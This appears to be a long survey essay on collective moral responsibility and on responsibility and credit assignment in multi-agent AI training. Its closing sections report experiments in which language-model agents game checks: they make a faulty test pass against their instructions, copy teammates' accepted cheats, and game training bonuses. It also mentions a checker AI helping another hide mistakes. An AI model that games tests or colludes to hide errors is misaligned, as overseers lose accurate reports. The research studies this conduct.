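To be responsible, a group must also be able to judge what is right and wrong and to act on those judgments. It must have the information it needs to judge its options, or reasonable access to it, and control over which option it chooses. List thinks that well-organized companies can meet these conditions, for example through compliance departments and ethics committees. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are "conversable", meaning that other people can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back. One might object that only the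 people inside a company understand reasons. List replies that the company as a whole must respond to reasons, but that it doesn't matter how it does so. This reply is more convincing for a company that changes its policy after criticism than for one that only writes a good response.

The third premise is the most disputed. List thinks members are responsible for what their group does only if they played certain roles, such as carrying out the act knowingly and willingly, authorizing it or designing the organization. He sees no reason why their combined responsibility should always match the harm. His main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures, but no individual bore enough legal responsibility to seem to fit the disaster. *Responsibility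 Incorporated* makes the related point that members may have excuses the company lacks. For example, an employee may not have known that a colleague had skipped a safety check, while the company could have made sure somebody knew.

The discursive dilemma gives this premise some formal support. List cites impossibility results showing that a group that wants to keep its judgments consistent generally can't let its judgment on each question depend only on what its members think about that question. The board's decision to release the waste depended on the directors' opinions about the tank and the fish, not on their opinions about the release. This shows that a group's judgments can differ from its members' judgments, but not yet that a group can be to blame when its members are not.

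The ferry case also doesn't quite show that a group can be responsible when no member is. A commentator described the company as sloppy "from top to bottom", which suggests that many people were each somewhat careless. The law may have had no good way to deal with many small faults.

### Cooper's stew

Cooper's *Collective Responsibility* reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of group agents. When people say that their stamp collection is old, they usually mean that each stamp is old. But a stew can be delicious even if none of its ingredients is delicious alone. Cooper thinks that a group's responsibility is sometimes like the age of the stamps, in that each member is responsible, but sometimes like the flavor of the stew, in that the group can be responsible even if no member is.

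He gives the example of a tennis club that has to close. The committee tried hard, the members paid their subscriptions promptly and everyone tried to be friendly, but the club had no team spirit and its social events were miserable failures. Someone who knew the club blames it as a whole for closing, but does not blame anybody in it. Cooper defends this judgment in four steps:

1. A statement about the club does not mean the same as a set of statements about particular members, because it remains the same club when members join or leave.
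2. A detailed enough description of the members' behavior and attitudes might still imply that the club would fail.
3. That description need not blame any of the members, just as a description of the ingredients need not call any of them delicious.
4. People judge clubs and individuals by different standards. A club can therefore fall short of what they expect of a club even if every member does what they expect of a member.

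If Cooper is right, the efficiency axiom fails for groups like the tennis club. But the comparison with a stew doesn't show that the club deserves blame rather than just being a bad club, because a stew can taste terrible without being responsible for anything.

Cooper also accepts that the club could have avoided closing only if its members had been different people or had different characters. He denies that responsibility requires the ability to avoid an outcome, and compares the club to an unskilled driver who could not have avoided a crash that most drivers would have. But the driver could perhaps have practiced more or stayed off the road. It is harder to say what the club should have done, so anyone who accepts List's condition of control has reason to doubt that the club was responsible.

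### The individualist case

Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, is especially certain that nobody can be responsible for another person's conduct, and he calls group responsibility a "barbarous" notion. He argues that if people literally shared responsibility, they would all be equally good or bad whatever each of them did. He accepts that a teacher may have to punish a whole class when the culprit is unknown, that the law may treat a company as a single person, and that countries may have to impose sanctions on a whole nation. But he regards these as practical measures that often make innocent people suffer.

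List can agree with much of this. If the ferry company was responsible for the disaster, that does not make its blameless employees guilty. But Lewis's concern about punishment remains, since shareholders, employees or customers may pay the company's fine.

Individualists can also look for faults outside the final decision. Director B, who thought the waste would kill the fish, could have objected to the voting rule, warned the river authority or resigned. The people who designed the rule and those who kept using it may also be at fault. Unorganized fishermen may have a duty to try to organize. Many apparent gaps in responsibility shrink or disappear once we count duties to organize, object or leave.

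These duties still leave some gaps in responsibility. The members of Cooper's tennis club, for example, seem to have done all that anyone could ask of them. And failing to object is usually a lesser fault than causing the harm. B may deserve some blame for not objecting to the rule, but less than a sole owner who releases waste expecting it to kill the fish. List claims that even the sum of such lesser faults may not match the harm.

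One can also accept that the members' responsibility falls short without blaming the company. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* argues that holding corporations morally responsible is incompatible with the basic values of a liberal society, and that anything desirable it achieves could be achieved without it. For example, courts can make a company pay for a harm without deciding whether it is morally guilty.

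### Whether honest voters are responsible

Braham and van Hees, in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), think Pettit was too quick to conclude that no member is responsible in such cases. They developed their answer in later work. In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), they hold autonomous people responsible for an outcome if their action was a cause of it under the NESS test and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

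The directors could best avoid contributing to the release by answering no to both questions, whatever they believed. None of them did this, so all three are responsible. A responsibility gap appears only if answering dishonestly is not a reasonable option. Braham and van Hees call this gap a normative void because it results from a moral rule against dishonest voting.

Their answer makes B responsible for the deaths of the fish. B warned the board that the waste was harmful, but also said truthfully that the tank was nearly full. Holding B responsible might be fair in a parliament, where members often vote tactically, but it seems less fair on a board that needs to know whether its tank is full.

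Gaps can also arise without any rule against dishonesty. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Neither had a better way to make the meeting happen, so neither is responsible for missing it. Braham and van Hees warn that such failures can be serious, citing a share-cropping example from India in which a similar coordination problem is thought to contribute to poverty.

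Even when somebody is always responsible, different people may be responsible for different parts of the outcome. Suppose a hiring committee is tied between three candidates, and the chair breaks the tie by voting for Ben. Ben and Alice both study social choice theory, while Charlie is an econometrician. Members who voted for Alice did what they could to avoid hiring a man, but not to avoid hiring a social choice theorist. The reverse is true of members who voted for Charlie.

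| Voted for | Responsible for hiring a man | Responsible for hiring a social choice theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Ben (the chair) | yes | yes |
| Alice | no | yes |
| Charlie | yes | no |

Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation. They prove that a procedure with at least three possible outcomes can rule out both gaps and fragmentation only if it is a plain dictatorship. Their theorem does not show how often either problem occurs. They also count every feature of an outcome, including ones that may not matter morally, although they note that the proof does not need them all. The elected-dictatorship theorem in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* needs no condition about fragmentation, because it uses a stricter definition of responsibility.

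They would rather accept fragmentation than gaps, but fragmentation has drawbacks too. They argue that in the 2000 US presidential election, people in Florida who voted for Ralph Nader were responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because a vote for Al Gore would have made it less likely, and that Gore's voters were not responsible. To avoid responsibility, Nader's supporters would have had to vote against the candidate who best represented their values.

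### When a committee can leave a gap

Duijf and Van De Putte study which voting procedures can leave gaps even if members may answer dishonestly. They assume that members know the rules but have no idea how the others will vote. One vote is better than another for avoiding a decision if it avoids that decision whenever the other would, and in at least one further case. Members are responsible for a decision if they could have cast a better vote for avoiding it.

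Under this definition, the factory's board can never leave a responsibility gap when it releases waste. A director's best vote for avoiding a release is no to both questions, and the factory releases waste only if at least two directors each answer yes to at least one question.

Other procedures can leave gaps. Suppose three experts advise a government on a farm policy by voting on three questions:

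- Would the policy create significant inequality among farmers?
- Would it produce a surplus of food?
- Does the country need a surplus?

Three experts vote on whether a policy would create inequality, whether it would produce a surplus, and whether the country needs a surplus. The government adopts the policy only if the majority answers no to the first question and gives the same answer to the other two. All three experts answer that the policy would create no inequality but would produce a surplus the country does not need, so the government rejects it. An expert's vote that there would be no surplus would help avoid the rejection if the others said that the country did not need one, but would make rejection more likely if they said that it did. Since the experts do not know how the others will vote, no vote is better for avoiding the rejection than the one they cast, and none of them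 is responsible for it.

Duijf and Van De Putte prove that if a yes to each question always counts in the same direction, a group can be responsible for a decision only when at least one member is. They find gaps, where the group is responsible but no member is, in a familiar procedure. A committee invites job candidates who meet all three of its criteria, rejects those who meet none and discusses the rest. No member is ever responsible for the decision to discuss a candidate, because any answer about a criterion might help or hinder that decision.

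The farm example is nearly the reverse of Pettit's, in which every member of the hiring committee opposed its decision. The experts' own answers all support rejecting the policy, so it seems odd that nobody is responsible for rejecting it. Duijf and Van De Putte's definition has this result because it depends only on what members could have done to avoid a decision, not on what they believed or wanted.

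### Many hands and no hands

It can also be hard to tell who is responsible when several people are. The political theorist Dennis Thompson observed in 1980 that many officials contribute to government decisions in many ways, which makes it difficult "even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. Duijf and Van De Putte distinguish it from the "problem of no hands", in which no member is responsible. Braham and van Hees use Thompson's term more broadly, to include both gaps and fragmentation.

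A complete record of what everyone did and knew can help to distinguish the problem of many hands from a true responsibility gap. Investigators with such a record might find that many people at the ferry company each had a small share of responsibility, but they might still find nobody to blame in Cooper's tennis club. Better records and clearer duties can therefore help with the problem of many hands, but a true gap requires either a different procedure or a willingness to hold the group responsible.

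Holding the group responsible may not make anyone act differently. Jiang and Naumov warn that it can lead to a circle of blame among the members. Their warning applies to any group whose members could together have prevented the outcome, such as the 100 fishermen, even if the group is not an agent in List's sense.

### AI systems and group agents

List describes a group agent as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. He argues that if a company can be responsible, an AI system that meets the same conditions could be too. In 2021, he thought existing systems didn't meet them.

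List is concerned about a different kind of responsibility gap, in which an AI system causes harm but cannot be responsible, and the people involved are not fully responsible either. Its developers, owners, operators and regulators may all have been careful. List does not think unpredictable behavior alone excuses them, but he compares them to parents, who are not normally responsible for what their adult children do. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can bear responsibility themselves or their legal representatives take on full responsibility for them.

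*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects to both options. Requiring AI systems to be moral agents could keep a medical system off the market even if it made diagnoses more accurate. Making somebody else fully liable is unfair if, as List assumes, nobody was fully responsible. Victims could be compensated through insurance without anyone being found at fault. The reply also treats AI that can reason as largely hypothetical. That view is out of date, but the objections don't depend on it.

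The reply also questions the comparison with companies. People make up a company, and some of them have agreed to answer for what it does, but people do not make up an AI system in the same way. List accepts this difference but does not think it weakens his case. What a company thinks and does is determined by what its members think and do, so one might expect its responsibility to reduce to theirs. There is less reason to expect this kind of reduction with an AI system, because its developers only influence it.

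### When AI agents form a group agent

Several AI agents that work together do not automatically form a group agent. List notes that striking workers and villagers who jointly provide a public good remain separate agents, even though they cooperate and may share intentions. By the same reasoning, two self-driving cars that coordinate at a junction are still two agents.

To be a group agent, the team itself would need beliefs and goals, and would have to act on them in a way we could not explain well without treating it as an agent. List adds that group agents need to combine information from different sources, keep their judgments consistent and update them as things change, though their members can still disagree. To be responsible, the team would also need the information and control to make its choices, and a way to judge right and wrong and respond to criticism as a whole.

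The factory's voting rule would not be enough to make a team of three AI agents responsible as a group. If the agents voted as the directors did, the team would reach a conclusion that most of its members rejected. But the rule alone would not give the team goals of its own or allow it to reconsider the release when someone objected.

It is less clear whether the individual AI agents would also have to understand moral reasons. A company's ability to respond to reasons may come from its human members, and a team of AI agents has none. List thinks a different mechanism could produce the same ability, but does not claim that any existing system has it. The agenda for the University of Oxford's 2025 conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* begins with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group that includes both people and AI systems can be blameworthy.

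## Using responsibility to train and guide cooperating agents

Most of the measures so far assess what agents have already done, but developers can also use them to shape what agents do next. During training, developers can set each agent's reward according to its measured contribution, so that behavior that helped the team becomes more common. When choosing an action, an agent can also estimate how responsible it would be for a bad outcome and weigh this against the reward it expects.

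### Rewarding one agent's contribution

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to high rewards. If a whole team shares one reward, an agent can get a high reward for a useless or harmful action because its teammates did well. Credit assignment means working out how much each agent's action contributed. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, list the problem of credit assignment as one reason agents with exactly the same goal can fail to work together.

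A long-standing solution is the difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer described in 2001. It compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had taken a fixed default action and the others had acted as they did:

difference reward = team's reward − team's reward with this agent's action replaced by the default

Suppose the two factories share a reward of −1 if the fish die and 0 if they live, and the default is to hold back. Factory 1's difference reward is then:

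| What the factories do | Case A (both needed) | Case B (one is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pollute | −1 | 0 |
| Only Factory 1 pollutes | 0 | −1 |
| Factory 1 holds back | 0 | 0 |

When both factories pollute, each one's difference reward is −1 in case A, reflecting the harm it did, but 0 in case B, which gives it no information. Individual blameworthiness fails in the same way. If Factory 2 pollutes with probability p, Factory 1's average difference reward for polluting is −p in case A and −(1 − p) in case B, which is the negative of its blameworthiness in each case.

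Training usually includes some random variation, so in case B Factory 2 might refrain from polluting 5% of the time. Factory 1 would then lose 0.05 on average by polluting and could slowly learn to stop. But if polluting also saved the team money worth 0.1, Factory 1 would learn to keep polluting. With 100 fishermen, the learning signal would be even weaker.

The difference reward cannot fix this, because the amount it subtracts does not depend on what the agent did. An action that raises the agent's difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount, so the agent's best action stays the same. But the subtraction can help the agent learn faster by removing much of the variation that other agents cause.

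COMA, a method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the single default with an average over all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one. Suppose Factory 1 pollutes half the time and Factory 2 is polluting. In case A, the team gets −1 if Factory 1 pollutes and 0 if it holds back, so the average is −0.5. Factory 1 therefore gets −0.5 for polluting and +0.5 for holding back. In case B, it gets 0 for either. COMA estimates the team's reward for each action with a learned model called a critic, because an agent in a physical environment often can't go back and try the other actions.

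In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proposed rewarding agents for their causal influence on what other agents do. Hammond and colleagues cite this as one of several added motivations that have improved cooperation in simulated dilemmas. But strong influence can also be harmful, like that of a gang leader whose followers shoot whenever he does.

### Credit in teams of language models

When the agents are language models, each action is a whole message. There are too many possible messages to average over, so developers have had to find other ways to measure an agent's contribution.

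In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a pair of models on math problems, using a form of difference reward in which the default is for the agent to say nothing. The Thinker writes out reasoning, and the Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward the Solver gets when it answers alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets no credit, even if its reasoning was correct. This is case B with a good outcome. The Solver needs a different measure, because without the Solver there would be no answer.

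On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, this credit slightly improved accuracy for all four models they trained with one common algorithm. Other results were mixed. On a smaller set of competition problems, the change ranged from 15 percentage points better to 12.5 points worse, depending on the model. With a second algorithm, one model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. Li and colleagues also let the two models grade themselves and each other, but limited the effect of these grades to less than 0.2, compared with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This did not consistently beat a shared reward either.

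*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a method, named after the Shapley value, for assigning credit in a team of a planner and several workers. It removes a worker from a finished run and checks whether the answer is still correct. This measures the worker's marginal contribution to the full team rather than its Shapley value, so if two workers find the same essential fact, neither gets credit.

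The planner's credit is based on the average credit of its workers. A planner that acts only through others can therefore earn credit, whereas the effect decomposition described earlier gave it no share. But the average counts harmful workers as zero, so this part of the reward does not penalize the planner for using them.

Removing an agent also puts its teammates in a situation they would not normally face. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces one message with another that the same agent might have written, then lets the rest of the team finish the task. This works because a team that communicates only through text can be returned to any earlier point, as long as the system has recorded everything that affects what happens next.

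They tested this method on a team in which one agent writes a plan and the other writes the solution. For each problem, the first agent writes two plans, and the second writes four solutions based on each plan. If three solutions based on the first plan are correct but only one based on the second is, the first plan's credit is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5, and the second plan's is −0.5. The second agent makes new random choices each time, so the method cannot determine what a different plan would have changed in one particular run. That would matter for assigning blame, but training only requires estimating which plans work better on average.

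| Method | What it changes | Test | Gain over a shared reward, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | removes one agent | MATH500, four models | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| *Who Deserves the Reward?* | removes one worker | average of four sets of research questions | 1.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | replaces one message | MATH500, one model | 8.3 |

The experiments used different models and settings, so the gains are not directly comparable. The method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* also rewards agents for using tools correctly, which may account for some of its gain. Chen and colleagues' method raised accuracy on MATH500 from 74.5% to 82.8%. They repeated the training five times with each method. On an easier set of math problems, their method and the shared reward both reached 93.4%.

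Chen and colleagues also tested how well their method ranks alternative messages by comparing its rankings with rankings based on 16 new runs per message. The correlation was 0.69 for their method, which used four runs per message, and 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. But when they split the runs in half and ranked alternative opening messages separately with each half, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.64 with two agents to 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. This was mainly because changing the ten-agent team's opening message made almost no difference to the final answer, so there was little credit to assign.

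They trained only the two-agent team, on problems with answers that a computer can check. The method is also no longer guaranteed to be accurate if agents change something the system cannot restore, such as a live website. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (May 2026) found no other method in its collection that estimated credit for individual messages in this counterfactual way.

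Asking a language model to judge each agent's contribution takes less computation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), another survey, describes two ways to do this. In the first, a model reads the agents' whole conversation and assesses what each contributed. In the second, a model writes a short program that calculates credit for every run. Neither method checks what would have happened if the agents had acted differently, so the accuracy of the credit depends on the model's judgment.

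Developers can also avoid dividing credit among agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a main agent that splits tasks between subagents. The developers train only the main agent and freeze the subagents, because whether the final answer is correct does not show which subagents did well.

Even with only one agent to train, the developers needed more than a reward for the final answer. They added a bonus for creating subagents, because otherwise the main agent tended to do everything itself. They also had to add a bonus for finished subtasks, because the main agent could earn the first one by creating many subagents with no useful work to do. They phased out both bonuses during training.

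### Weighing responsibility against reward

Mu and Najib make responsibility a factor in the agent's own choice of action. Their example is again the two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. Braking would have stopped the first car with probability 0.8, and its degree of responsibility is 0.64. For the second car, the probability is 0.4 and the degree of responsibility is 0.24.

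These degrees are Shapley values. The value of a group of cars is the probability of a crash if the cars in the group do what they actually did and the others do their best to prevent it. The value is 1 for both cars, 0.6 for the first car alone, 0.2 for the second alone and 0.12 for the empty group. The first car therefore adds 0.48 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, which gives the average of 0.64. If both cars had braked and still crashed, all four values would be 0.12 and neither car would bear any responsibility.

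When choosing a strategy, each agent tries to maximize

expected reward − λ × its degree of responsibility

where λ sets how much weight responsibility gets. Each car's best choice may depend on what the other does, so Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose a car saves time worth 1 by not braking, and each car loses 1 in a crash. If λ is 0, neither car brakes. For example, if the second car does not brake, the first loses 1 in time by braking but reduces its expected loss from a crash by only 0.8.

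If λ is 1, braking also reduces the first car's responsibility by 0.64, so it brakes. The second car still doesn't, because when the first car brakes, braking by the second would reduce the probability of a crash and the second car's responsibility by only 0.08 each, at a cost of 1. The second car brakes only if λ is above 11.5.

| λ | Who brakes | Probability of a crash | Combined expected reward, before subtracting responsibility |
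|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | neither | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | first car | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 12 | both | 0.12 | −0.24 |

A moderate concern for responsibility gives the best combined result here. It makes the car with the better brakes stop and lets the other continue. A very strong concern makes a crash less likely, but the cars lose more in time than they gain in safety.

Mu and Najib's own example uses different rewards and has an equilibrium in which the cars brake with probabilities 0.42 and 0.625. These figures are unreliable because the formulas behind them give both cars zero responsibility when neither brakes, which contradicts the shares of 0.64 and 0.24.

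Finding an equilibrium can be slow. Mu and Najib prove that the problem is in PSPACE, so the memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the game, but the time may grow exponentially. Calculating an agent's responsibility alone involves every group the agent could join, and in a game with 20 agents, each could join 524,288 groups. Their proof covers only agents that choose based on the current state alone, and outcomes that consist of reaching or avoiding certain states.

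### Planning to avoid responsibility

Unlike Mu and Najib's agents, which need to know the probabilities, the agents in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* need only the rules of the situation and a list of possible starting points. Before choosing a plan, an agent checks whether it could end up responsible for a failure, considering everything the others might do. The most useful test is for passive responsibility, which an agent has if it could have prevented the failure by acting differently while everyone else acted the same.

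If Factory 1 pollutes in case B, it could be passively responsible, because Factory 2 might hold back. If Factory 1 holds back, it cannot be passively responsible, because the fish can die only if Factory 2 pollutes, which Factory 1 could not have prevented. The same is true of Factory 2. If both avoid plans that could make them responsible, both hold back and the fish live, although neither could have guaranteed this alone and they never communicated. The difference reward gives them no reason to stop when both are polluting, because it is based only on what the other factory actually did.

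The paper proves more generally that if every agent follows a plan that could never make it passively responsible for failure, the team succeeds whenever success is possible. The proof is by contradiction. If the team failed anyway, at least one agent's actions must have contributed to the failure. But whenever a plan could make an agent contribute to failure, the others could also act in a way that would make that agent passively responsible. So at least one agent's plan did not meet the condition.

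A safe plan does not always exist. Suppose two cars must pull over to the same side of the road to let an ambulance through. Whichever side one car chooses, the other might choose the opposite side, and the first car could then have prevented the failure by choosing the other side. Every plan might therefore make the car responsible, so the theorem does not help in this case.

Hammond and colleagues simulated a similar problem with two language models, one trained to pull over to the right, as in the US, and the other to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models needed a shared convention, and making them more averse to responsibility would not have given them one.

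The planning method also does not account for how likely the other agents are to follow a given plan, so an agent has to guard against a very unlikely plan as carefully as a likely one. Checking whether a plan could make an agent passively responsible is NP-complete, so it may take too long in large problems. The paper outlines how existing planning software could do these checks but does not test this.

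### Cooperating or just avoiding fault

Whether avoiding responsibility helps the team depends on how one measures responsibility. An agent cannot improve its difference reward by making the team's result worse. But under a rule that always divides the whole blame, an agent can sometimes reduce its share by doing worse, as in the earlier impossibility proof.

It also matters which outcomes the agent can be responsible for. In an example from *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, two cars reach a junction and will collide if both move at once. A car can avoid responsibility for a collision by waiting forever, but if both cars do this, neither crosses. Each would be actively responsible for its own failure to cross, but this affects its choice only if the designer has also made crossing a goal. The paper leaves the comparison of plans with several goals to future work.

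However, the paper proves that when an agent has a plan that guarantees success, the plans that guarantee success are exactly those that could never make the agent passively responsible for failure.

None of this work shows by experiment that agents cooperate better when they try to avoid responsibility. The training methods have been tested in experiments, but these measured whether teams gave more correct answers, not whether agents learned to shift blame. Mu and Najib's framework and the planning method are supported by proofs and small examples. Mu and Najib suggest combining their measure with reinforcement learning but have not done so.

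### What the 2025 report asks for

Hammond and colleagues want methods for encouraging cooperation to make realistic assumptions about who controls the agents. They warn that when independent, self-interested developers build the agents, a method is unlikely to help if it requires every agent to use the same learning algorithm or someone to change the agents' goals. This seriously limits difference rewards and Mu and Najib's λ. One developer can use either on its own team of agents, but a car company might prefer to leave λ at 0 and rely on its rivals' cars to brake.

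The report therefore recommends more work on peer incentives, where agents reward or penalize each other directly. In case B, for example, one factory might offer to pay the other for holding back. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues found that researchers had tried such methods only with relatively simple agents and environments. They called for versions that work with the most advanced models, and noted that agents would also need ways to monitor and pay each other. Agents from different developers may not have trained together, so they must also be able to work with unfamiliar partners.

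Hammond and colleagues also ask researchers to determine who is morally and legally responsible for harms that no single AI system caused. Even when a single agent causes harm, its developer and user may both escape liability because neither intended the harm or should have expected it. They suggest that if the law settled who is legally responsible for each agent, joint and several liability could help address harms that several agents caused together.

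Finally, they warn that cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable. Companies' pricing programs may learn to keep prices high together, and an AI system meant to check another may instead help it hide mistakes. Improving credit assignment could also make agents better at undesirable cooperation, because it trains them to increase whatever reward they share.

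## How language-model agents behave when they share a decision

Whether one agent shares responsibility for what another did often depends on how the second would have acted if the first had acted differently. Researchers can test this in teams of language models by running the same model thousands of times and changing one thing in its input.

### Influence and similarity

If two agents that are copies of one model both cheat on a task, the first may have influenced the second. They might also have cheated without any contact, because copies of a model react to the same task in similar ways.

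In the same way, two factories on a river may both pollute because Factory 2 copies Factory 1, or because both respond to the price of waste treatment. An observer can't tell these cases apart just by watching, but can by intervening. If someone stops Factory 1, Factory 2 will stop too only if it was copying.

Researchers can do the same with language models by including a teammate's work in what an agent reads, or leaving it out, while keeping the model, task and rules the same. A difference in behavior must then come from what the agent read. But the same text might have the same effect without a teammate's name on it. To test this, researchers need another comparison that changes only the supposed author.

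### Moral judgments alone and after discussion

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared how six language models judge moral dilemmas alone and in groups. In the solo condition, a model read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model were told to seek a consensus, discussed the dilemma for six rounds and then rated the decision privately. The experiments produced 50,801 valid ratings in total.

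Groups of models rated directly harming one person to help many, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others, as more acceptable than models working alone did. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. All six models shifted this way, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch. In a separate set of dilemmas about harm through inaction, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less accepting in groups.

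In one discussion, two agents considered a parent in wartime who must hand over one of two children to be killed or else lose both. The first agent began with a rating of 2. The agents then took turns raising their ratings, often citing each other's, until both reached 6. The first agent's private rating was 7.

The shift looks like influence, but the design can't confirm it, because six rounds of discussion give a model far more text to reason from than answering once alone. A model that wrote six reflections by itself might have shifted just as far.

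Diffusion of responsibility does not obviously explain the shift either. The agents only rated how acceptable a decision in a story would be, so none of them had an action to leave to another. Groups of three also did not shift significantly more than pairs, though a wider range of group sizes would be a better test.

### Pairs that share a risk

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, studied agents bound by a joint decision. They compared 400 pairs of agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, with 764 people who had played the same game. A short description in each agent's instructions made it cautious, neutral or bold about risk.

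Players chose a location from 1 to 9. Location L was worth L² points, but a predator was more likely to attack at higher numbers, and an attack took away 10 points. Each player played 120 rounds alone, then 60 with a partner. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices. Their gains and losses were doubled and split equally, so each partner received the full result. Each player then privately rated its own share of the credit or blame from 0 to 1.

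In pairs of people and pairs of agents, the cautious and the bold member moved toward each other on average. But for each step of distance from their partner, people moved about 0.37 steps closer in the next round, and agents only about 0.08. People also responded to their partner's latest move, whereas agents showed no detectable response. Agents were more likely to compromise when it raised their rewards, so they may have converged more because of the payoffs than because of their partners' behavior. Testing agents with partners whose choices are fixed in advance would help separate these two influences.

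People claimed more credit for gains than blame for losses, by 0.08, and agents did the same by 0.03. People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences showed less of this bias, with a correlation of −0.25. For agents the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04, indistinguishable from zero, after Okada and colleagues controlled for the distance between partners. Agents' statements about responsibility were therefore largely unrelated to how much they accommodated a partner.

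This contrast with people is tentative. Agents chose an even split in 74% of rounds, so their choices varied too little to reveal much correlation with other measures. The same control reduced the human correlation to −0.13, and the gap between −0.13 and −0.04 could be due to chance. The study also tested only one model, and the experimenters supplied its attitudes to risk.

Still, like people, the agents rated themselves more responsible when they had made the riskier choice. An investigator who asks such agents who was to blame may learn something about what each one chose, but little about its reasons.

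### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of influence. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid preregistered the designs and main analyses. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

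When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could read their teammates' submissions from the previous round, and any code that had passed the visible tests was labeled "accepted". Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These two figures mix influence with similarity. Teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that leads one copy of a model to cheat will probably lead others to cheat too. In later experiments, Vaid therefore planted the records, so that agents facing the same problems saw different numbers of accepted cheats:

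| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's high starting rate probably comes from one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence.

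All 84 agents copied a cheat that appeared to be a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt. Most of the effect therefore came from the accepted code itself rather than from its apparent author.

Vaid offers two explanations, and there is evidence for both. The first is that the label may act as permission. With the code unchanged, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that auditors had later overturned the decision to accept the code. The second is that the code supplies a method that works when every honest solution fails. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

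Honest agents can also lead others to cheat. When the record showed that six honest teammates had all failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each seeing the work of six neighbors, to test how far one agent's cheating would spread. One planted agent cheated in every round. Over three more rounds, the share of other agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12%.

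The influence did not always last. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second problem.

### Models that resist, and evidence from outside the tests

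Some models did not follow their teammates at all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Not all Claude models were this resistant. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models code from agents that had learned to cheat during training. After seeing ten examples of one kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. Most of the open-weight models also stayed near zero, but Hu and colleagues note that a low rate can mean that a model could not carry out the cheat rather than that it refused.

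Agents may also respond to news about a peer they never work with. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as purchasing assistants that had to follow an environmental rule. How often they obeyed depended partly on whether another agent had been fined or had escaped an audit. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, so one model's result does not reliably predict another's.

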